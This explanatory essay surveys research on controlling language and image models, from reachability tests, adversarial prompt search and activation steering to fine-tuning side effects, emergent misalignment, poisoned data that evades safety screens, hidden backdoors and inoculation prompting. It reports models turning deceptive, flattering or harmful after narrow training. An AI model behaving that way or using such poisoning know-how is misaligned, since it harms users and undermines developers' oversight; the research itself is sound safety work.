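A lender can retrain a credit model that has drifted, but someone who wants a more formal reply from a chatbot can usually only send another message. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, has exact terms for what that person can achieve.

The state of a system is whatever determines how it will respond next. For a chatbot, this is the conversation so far. The control input is what the operator can choose, such as the next message. The measured output is the property the operator cares about, such as the length of the reply or its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The reachable set contains every output $y$ that some sequence of available inputs can produce from a starting state $x_0$ after $t$ turns:

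$$R_t(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

The controllable set contains the outputs that are reachable from every starting state:

$$C_t = \bigcap_{x_0} R_t(x_0)$$

Suppose a hotel wants its chatbot to write short, medium or long replies. In a new conversation, the staff can get all three lengths. After a guest has made a long complaint, no instruction produces a short reply, so the controllable set, which contains the lengths the staff can get in every conversation, is only medium and long. Requests for those two lengths can still fail if the chatbot writes a long reply when the staff ask for a medium one, and a medium reply when they ask for a long one. Staff who knew about the swap could get the length they wanted by asking for the other, but only if the swap happened every time.

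Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues argue in *GenCtrl* (2026) that current methods of controlling generative models assume that the output is possible, that it is possible from any starting point, and that it matches the request. The team, mostly from Apple, developed a way to test these assumptions without looking inside the model.

### Estimating what a model can reach

Nobody can try every message, so the method relies on random samples:

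1. Divide the possible outputs into bins. For formality, ten bins of width 0.1 cover the scale.
2. Pick a starting prompt at random.
3. Pick a request at random, such as a formality of 0.26, run the conversation for a fixed number of turns, and record which bin the last reply falls into.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The bins that came up are the estimated reachable set for that starting prompt.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other starting prompts, and keep only the bins that came up for all of them.

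The number of samples for each starting prompt follows from a short calculation. If a bin receives at least a share $p$ of the replies, $m$ independent samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of $N$ such bins is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than an acceptable risk $\delta$, and requiring at least one sample per bin, gives

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

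With 10 bins, a threshold of 5% and a risk of 5%, the formula gives 104 samples. It makes no assumptions about how the model works, so this number can be higher than necessary. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on one model, about 40 samples were enough.

They count an output as controllable if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting prompts can reach it, and they set this share at 90%. An output that falls short of the standard appears in all $k$ reachable sets with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. The number of starting prompts needed is

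$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and $\delta_C$ is the risk of exceeding that limit. With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and $\delta_C$ at 2.5%, this comes to 64 starting prompts.

The risks compound across those prompts. If each of the 64 reachable sets had a 5% risk of being incomplete, the guarantee that all are complete would hold with a probability of only $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each set can have a risk of only about 0.04%, which takes 198 samples instead of 104. The whole test then needs 12,672 conversations. Cheng and colleagues' software divides the risk to minimise this total.

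Both formulas depend on the requests the researchers sample. A missing bin means few of those requests led to it, and a better prompt might still reach it. The second formula also limits only wrong inclusions. If 5% of starting prompts cannot reach an output, that output will appear in all 64 sets only about 4% of the time, even though it meets the 90% standard. The estimate can therefore leave out such outputs, although Cheng and colleagues write that it never does. A small estimated set may reflect a few difficult starting prompts.

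### What the tests found

In the main test, three small language models had to write a story at a given level of formality. A separate model scored each attempt, and an automatic message then gave the model being tested the requested and actual scores. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the whole range of formality within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. With five examples in the first message, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

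Feedback worked unevenly in the conversations with Qwen3-4B, the best of the three models. When asked for 25.65% formality, it wrote a first sentence that scored 12.27% and a second that scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it scored 99.72% on its first attempt. The next three attempts differed only in their last words and scored about 99.6%, and the fifth repeated the second exactly. These attempts still count as successes because the tolerance is ten percentage points.

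Larger models covered more of the formality range but did not necessarily match requests well. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, giving them no examples in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. A model that ignored the request and always wrote at 0.5 would also miss by 0.25, and replies with random formality would miss by 0.33.

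A model can also match requests well on average without being controllable. When asked for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind, but it could not produce both kinds from enough of the starting prompts to count as controllable. Performance on one task was also a poor guide to performance on another. Qwen3-4B passed the even-or-odd test perfectly, but when asked for sentences with a particular average word length, it covered only 7% of the range and often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range.

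Image generators had trouble with counting and positions. When prompts asked for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind, the best generator, FLUX-s, was off by 3.5 objects for the median kind, compared with about 7 for a number picked at random. Positions were harder, and the models tended to put the object in the centre regardless of where the prompt asked for it. Colour saturation is the clearest example of models being able to produce an output but not producing it on request. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images across the whole range of saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

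All of these models are small by current standards. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models covered more of the formality range, up to 14 billion parameters, so the results probably understate the range that leading models can reach. But the match between requested and actual formality improved little beyond 4 billion parameters, so size alone may not be enough for a model to produce 26% formality on request.

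### A theory in which models are controllable

The failures seem to contradict an earlier theoretical result. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) concluded that a user can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaningful state, given enough time and memory.

Their main theorem treats a conversation as a sequence in which the user and the chatbot take turns adding one token. Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, and the rest of the conversation is fixed. If the chatbot answers A with B, B with C, and C with A, the user can get any reply by choosing the right token. If it answers both A and B with C, and C with A, the user cannot get B. Soatto and colleagues proved that the user can control the last few tokens of a conversation if the chatbot's replies always follow the first pattern, in which every reply comes from exactly one input. They also proved a partial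 converse, that control is impossible if some token is never a reply.

The theorem does not establish whether real models follow the first pattern. Soatto and colleagues postulate that a well-trained model follows it, with high probability, once sentences with the same meaning are grouped. They support the postulate with an argument but do not prove it, and their experiments do not test controllability itself. They consider only text that a person could have written and posted online, because they cannot predict how a model will react to gibberish.

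The theory therefore assumes much of what *GenCtrl* sets out to measure, namely that every output has an input that produces it. The theory also lets the user send any meaningful message, while Cheng and colleagues' requests followed a fixed template for at most five turns. They had checked by hand that some input could produce even the extreme formality values of 0 and 1, but an ordinary request often failed to produce them. An operator could always paste in a text with the right formality and ask the model to repeat it, but would have to write the text first.

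Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how much an operator can achieve with unrestricted input. They took snippets of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and used search algorithms to find up to ten tokens to put in front, so that the model's most probable next token would be one they had chosen. The search could use any tokens, including meaningless strings. They tested three models from 2023, the largest with 40 billion parameters:

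| Chosen next token | How often the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| The one that really came next on Wikipedia | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model found most probable | At least 85% |
| Any token, from the most to the least probable (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

The true figures may be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. In some cases, adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt made one of the least probable next tokens the most probable. A model can therefore be made to produce a token that is very improbable under normal conditions. But getting a model to produce one token is much easier than controlling its whole reply.

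Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. The layer's output is partly due to the fixed text and partly due to the operator's $k$ added tokens. Let $b$ be the size of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the desired output, and let $\gamma$ be a bound on how much each added token can do to cancel it. The desired output is unreachable if

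$$b > k\gamma$$

If $b$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can work. A longer prompt might work, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because it can only show that an output is unreachable. The theorem also assumes a maximum size for the vectors that represent the tokens, and it does not cover a complete model with many layers.

Controllability is not always desirable. Soatto and colleagues point out that if any meaningful state is reachable, an attacker can reach harmful ones too. They suggest that a developer could design the sampling process to keep the model away from harmful states, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles.

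### Feedback inside the model

The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes prompting as open-loop control, in which the operator chooses the input in advance and does not correct it along the way. Closed-loop control measures the output and adjusts the input in response. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue that reliable behaviour needs this kind of feedback while the model is running, because training can't anticipate every user and situation. They compare language models to jet engines and chemical reactors, which engineers learned to control by monitoring a few important quantities, without a complete theory of how they behave.

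The formality test already used feedback, and the replies still overshot. The feedback was only another message, and nothing fixed how strongly the model would react to it. Activation steering gives the operator a more direct way to intervene. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To make a model less toxic, researchers run it on toxic and harmless examples, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector $r$. They then add it to the activations $x$ while the model writes:

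$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. This needs access to the model's internals but, unlike further training, leaves its weights unchanged.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several popular steering methods are equivalent to proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the current error. Proportional control usually leaves some error. Suppose the activations start 4 units from their target, and at each layer the correction halves the gap before the layer adds 1 unit back. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and settles at 2, where the correction removes as much as the layer adds. A stronger correction would leave a smaller gap but could make the activations swing back and forth.

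The standard remedy in engineering is a PID controller, which adds two terms. If $e_k$ is the gap at layer $k$, the correction is

$$K_p\, e_k \;+\; K_i\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{k-1}) \;+\; K_d\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

where the three constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set the strength of each term.

The sum of past gaps keeps growing until the gap closes, so it can remove an error proportional control leaves behind. It can also push the activations past the target. The last term reduces this overshoot by responding to how quickly the gap is changing. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the sum can cancel only disturbances in directions the steering can influence, so some error may remain.

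They tested the method on 1,000 prompts from a collection used to study toxic text. The table compares it with no steering and with Mean-AcT, a proportional method that also takes account of corrections in earlier layers:

| Model | Steering | Toxic replies (classifier) | Toxic replies (language model as judge) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.2% | 13.4% | 53.1% |
| | Proportional | 0.7% | 3.2% | 51.8% |
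| | PID | 0.5% | 2.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.8% | 15.0% | 65.3% |
| | Proportional | 1.2% | 5.1% | 64.2% |
| | PID | 0.7% | 4.4% | 64.5% |

Steering of either kind produces most of the improvement and lowers general knowledge scores by one or two points. PID adds a small further benefit, and the reported margins of error for the two methods overlap in all four toxicity comparisons. The feedback operates only while researchers compute the vectors from example data. The finished vectors are the same for every user, so they do not change when a conversation starts to go wrong.

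### The side effects of control

Toxicity is a general quality of a text, and operators often want something more specific. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with six steering methods, none using PID, on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. One test had five simple rules, such as writing only in lower case or ending with the sentence "Hope this helps!". With the rule in the prompt, the models followed it in 90% to 96% of replies on average. When steering replaced the written rule, the best methods reached 28% to 39%, and none ever produced the fixed ending. The missing ending is not surprising, since a steering vector shifts the whole text in one direction, while a fixed ending requires exact words in one place.

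Getting the requested behaviour can also make the model worse at its task. When Cai and colleagues tried to shorten the models' reasoning on mathematics problems, the results were as follows. For each model, the steering row shows the method that shortened the reasoning most:

| Model | Method | Change in length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompting | −41.5% | 80.6% | 77.0% |
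| | Steering | −3.2% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | −29.6% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| | Steering | −22.8% | 50.6% | 33.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | −38.4% | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| | Steering | −2.3% | 48.4% | 48.4% |

Prompting shortened the reasoning considerably but lowered accuracy by three to five points. Steering barely changed the length on two of the models. On Llama, it shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy by 17 points, a loss that measuring only length would have missed.

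Similar problems appeared when the models had to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method led to the right first decision in 42.0% of cases, slightly more than prompting's 40.5%. In some tasks, the user then supplied the missing information and the model had to complete the request. The steered model got both steps right in 16.3% of those tasks, compared with 24.5% for the prompted model.

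Steering did help on one set of mathematics problems, where the best method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.4% to 84.3%, while a prompt intended to improve its reasoning lowered it to 79.3%. However, none of the steering methods improved its accuracy on a second set, from the AMC competition. An operator therefore needs to measure both the target behaviour and performance on the underlying task, using inputs other than those used to build the steering vector.

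### Guaranteeing the form of a reply

Constrained decoding enforces rules about form more dependably than prompting or steering. A language model gives every token a probability of coming next, and the software that runs the model normally picks from all of them. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 20%, "no" 10% and everything else 70%. If the rule allows only "yes" or "no", their probabilities become 67% and 33%.

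The reply then has the right form whatever the earlier conversation contained, provided that the software applies the rule correctly and the reply doesn't reach its length limit before it is complete. This would have solved several of the tasks above, because software can block capital letters and commas, add a fixed ending, or require the last digit of a number to be even. It cannot enforce 26% formality in the same way, because no rule about individual tokens defines how formal a story is.

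The method also doesn't make the content correct. If a hotel required every refund to include a booking number and an amount in pounds, the chatbot would always fill in both fields but could still refund the wrong guest. The rule can even hide useful information. In the yes-or-no example, much of the other 70% might have been on replies such as "I can't tell from this photograph", but the user would see only "yes" or "no".

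## Can one behaviour be corrected without changing others?

Rules about the form of a reply can't stop a hotel's chatbot from paying refunds to guests who have no right to them. To correct that, the hotel can fine-tune the model on examples of the right decision. If training succeeds, the model will handle the requests in those examples correctly. Its responses to other requests may also change, depending on how training alters the weights that all requests share.

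A model with three weights is enough to show this. Its features are whether a guest asks for a refund, whether the room flooded, and whether the guest changed their mind. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present and pays the refund if the total is above zero. The weights start at 1, 0 and 0, so it pays everyone who asks.

The hotel trains it on one request from a guest who changed their mind, until the score falls from 1 to −2. That request has two features, and each training step moves their weights by the same amount, so the weights end at −0.5, 0 and −1.5. A guest with a flooded room now scores −0.5 instead of 1, and the model refuses that guest too. If $a$ is the corrected request and $b$ is another one, each written as a list of ones and zeros, the change in the score of $b$ is

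$$\Delta f(b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{a \cdot a}\,\Delta f(a)$$

The two requests share one feature and $a$ has two, so the second score moves half as far as the first. The formula holds approximately for small changes in a neural network if we replace $a$ and $b$ with the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights.

Weights of 1, 0 and −3 would also have made the correction, without changing the score of the guest whose room flooded. Both solutions fit the example equally well, so the correction is underspecified. If the hotel adds the flooded room to the training data with a target score of 1, the weights end at 0, 1 and −2 and both decisions are right. But the model has no feature for being charged twice, and the score of a guest with that complaint drops from 1 to 0, which is the border between payment and refusal.

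### Forgetting

Training on a new task can destroy an old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network that learned to add one to a digit but lost that skill when they trained it to add two.

Large language models forget less. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, most of them containing bad advice or other undesirable answers, then tested the models on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on average and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six changed by less than two. Some of the damage did not show up in these tests. Qwen3-8B's score rose by a point, but its share of coherent replies to other prompts fell by 26.5 points.

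Developers can mix old examples with the new ones to protect existing skills, but they may not think to include examples of every skill.

### Better on the task, worse elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also do harm when the model's score on the new task goes up. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, started from image networks pretrained on large collections. They compared fine-tuning every weight with training only the last layer, and averaged the results over ten datasets with a distribution shift:

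| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 83% | 66% |
| All weights | 85% | 59% |
| Last layer first, then all weights | 86% | 69% |

For example, suppose a model has two inputs and the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained model already computes the right feature, $x_1 + x_2$, and the last layer only has to multiply it by 2. In all the new training examples, however, $x_2$ is zero. Training only the last layer still gives a multiplier of 2, which is correct for every input.

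If training also changes the feature, in very small steps and with the multiplier starting at zero, it ends with the feature $1.6x_1 + x_2$ and a multiplier of 1.25. Within the feature, only the coefficient of $x_1$ changes, because the examples contain no $x_2$. The output is $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is exactly right on the training data but nearly 40% too low for an input that consists only of $x_2$. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Setting the multiplier to 2 before training the feature prevents it, because the training error is then already zero and the feature doesn't change.

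"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proves that, in networks with two linear layers, fine-tuning all the weights can do worse on shifted data than training the last layer alone, and that stopping early doesn't solve the problem. The theory requires good pretrained features and a large shift. Fine-tuning all the weights did better with weaker features, and on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, where the shift is small.

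### New facts and deleted ones

Editing a model to correct a single fact may not correct other answers that depend on that fact. Suppose a hotel moves its check-out time from 11 to 10 and edits its model until the model answers "10" when asked what time guests must leave. If a guest then asks whether leaving at half past ten is on time, the model may still say yes.

Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 factual edits to language models in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), using questions about what follows from each edit. The leading editing methods failed to change the models' knowledge consistently, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. The study used models from 2023, but the difficulty doesn't come from their size. Any edit has to update what follows from the new fact without altering facts that should stay the same.

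Unlearning has the opposite aim, to make a model lose knowledge. A low score afterwards can mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer produces it when asked. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested which was true. They retrained models on some of the unlearned facts, then asked about others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

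*Beyond Data Filtering*, which Anthropic summarises on its Alignment Science Blog, describes another method, which confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's weights so that developers can easily remove it after training. Developers must decide what to isolate before the model has learned it.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a side effect less closely related to the correction than those described so far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not warn about it. When they then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The original model gave no such answers.

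The controls make ordinary damage from fine-tuning an unlikely explanation for the result. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Models trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a class did not change in this way on the same questions either. According to a forum post on model organisms for emergent misalignment (models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it), the effect was most prominent in GPT-4o and, among models with public weights, in Qwen-Coder-32B. Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publication, and those experts had not expected the result.

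*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the finding and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree when trained on wrong advice.

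They also found the effect in reinforcement learning, when they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. In the earlier experiments, another model had written the bad answers, and its text might have contained more than the mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the reward is only a number.

Other work found emergent misalignment in more models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families, in models as small as half a billion parameters. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports rates of 9.5% to 23.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B after training on harmful data.

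Comparing such rates is risky, because they depend on the training data, the questions and the model that judges the answers. Domingues and colleagues therefore used one procedure for all eight of their models. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, on about 3,200 prompts, and left out prompts from the field that the fine-tuning data came from. If a behaviour's rate is $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, the shift is

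$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so a rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4. These are the averages over the 13 datasets:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception only |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 |

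Models trained on the same prompts with good answers had shifts near zero. Model size doesn't explain why some models changed more than others. The two newest models changed least. However, Domingues and colleagues trained small add-on weights instead of the whole model, and because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the add-ons left many of the layers that combine information across tokens untouched. This may explain why it changed so little. Ministral's high figure may be partly due to its loss of skill. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

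Their results show that a single misalignment rate can miss changes in individual behaviours. When the same models answered the original eight questions, those trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Across all combinations, this rate correlated strongly with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84). But two fine-tuned models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, four times what measurement noise would produce.

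### Why would bad code lead to bad advice?

Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. A language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious speaker, because such a speaker would give bad advice. The model then also shows that speaker's other behaviours more often.

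Researchers broke GPT-4o's internal activations into about two million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. One of these features responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature led to misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

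This explains what spreads, but not why training doesn't just teach the model to write bad code and leave its other behaviour unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) shows that a model can learn this narrow solution if training includes an extra penalty based on how far two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, training favours the general solution because it reaches a lower loss and is more robust to small disturbances. The two accounts are compatible, since a ready-made character may be the kind of general solution that training finds easily.

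Another explanation attributes broad misalignment to the intention that the training data imply. The result for insecure code written for a class supports this, since only the code's purpose had changed. But in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some broad misalignment after training on merely odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model infers ill will from such answers anyway, which is possible but makes the explanation harder to refute. As Domingues and colleagues point out, the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training settings, so the existing results cannot show which is right.

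### When the data look clean

If bad examples cause the problem, developers could try to remove them before training. In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026) showed that data can pass an automatic safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They deliberately made the test one-sided by letting the Claude model that wrote the data practise against the screen as often as it needed to. The result therefore does not estimate how often such data occur by accident, and screening is only one of several defences that developers use.

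The effect of a training example also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue) when training also includes clean, contrasting data. One would expect the clean data to weaken the effect of the poison instead.

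The refund model helps explain this. With one training example, training split the change evenly between "asks for a refund" and "changed their mind", because nothing in the data separated them. When the hotel added the flooded guest as a contrast, the weight on "changed their mind" moved from −1.5 to −2, and the model tied its refusals more closely to that feature. This was an improvement for the hotel, but in poisoned data the same contrast can tie an unwanted behaviour to its cue. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model of this kind as a possible explanation. They demonstrated the effect in small language models and an image classifier, so its strength in the largest models is unknown. Still, checking each dataset separately can miss the effect of combining them.

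### Good behaviour spreads too

Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Narrow training can therefore repair behaviour well outside its own subject, presumably for the same reason that it can damage it.

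The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that the health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment more than the original tendency to write insecure code.

Mixing good examples into the training data from the start also helps, at least on standard tests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as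 a Python string, which resembles the coding data:

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Mixing good conversations into the training data taught the models to behave well in ordinary conversation, but some bad behaviour remained in settings that looked like code, even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Models retrained on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code could also pass the standard test but still fail when the prompt contained a cue related to code.

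This also changes how to interpret one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with a stated teaching purpose becomes misaligned when the question mentions an educational purpose, so stating the purpose in training had confined the misalignment but not prevented it.

These datasets are artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues point out that mixing and retraining often remove misalignment from ordinary use and reduce it elsewhere. A developer who relies on these methods should repeat the safety tests in formats that resemble the suspect data.

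### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training examples but not the answers. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learns both habits. When the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and left it out after training, the model replied in English but still often in capitals.

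Their explanation is that training changes a model most where the answer is surprising. The instruction already makes Spanish probable, so the model has little left to learn about Spanish, but the capital letters are still unexpected. Consistent with this, the instruction has to describe the unwanted habit to work. In training on insecure code, an instruction that the assistant's code often has subtle errors reduced broad misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors had no effect.

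Telling the model in one sentence during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code, answers that cheat a grading test, and odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habits in the data, and their scores on general tests were not significantly worse than those of models trained without the sentence. Tan and colleagues repeated the main result on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in the reinforcement learning of its production models.

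Certain prompts can still trigger the behaviour after inoculation. Tan and colleagues noticed that some instructions, such as "You write insecure code", still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt itself had this effect, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when models were trained on answers they had written themselves or on answers that included reasoning. Production training tends to have both features, so the problem may be smaller there than in the experiments on insecure code.

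*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines seven such experiments and raises a related objection. Inoculation trains a model with different prompts from those used to test it. A model that learns a behaviour with one kind of prompt may not show it with another, whatever instructions the prompts contain, so some of the measured benefit could come from the change of prompt alone. Tan and colleagues' comparison of similar instructions partly answers this objection, because a change of prompt alone would have helped in both cases.

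Developers may eventually be able to automate the search for corrections with fewer side effects. Anthropic had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery, and measured general capability as well as safety. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. But Anthropic says the training may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and the company did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
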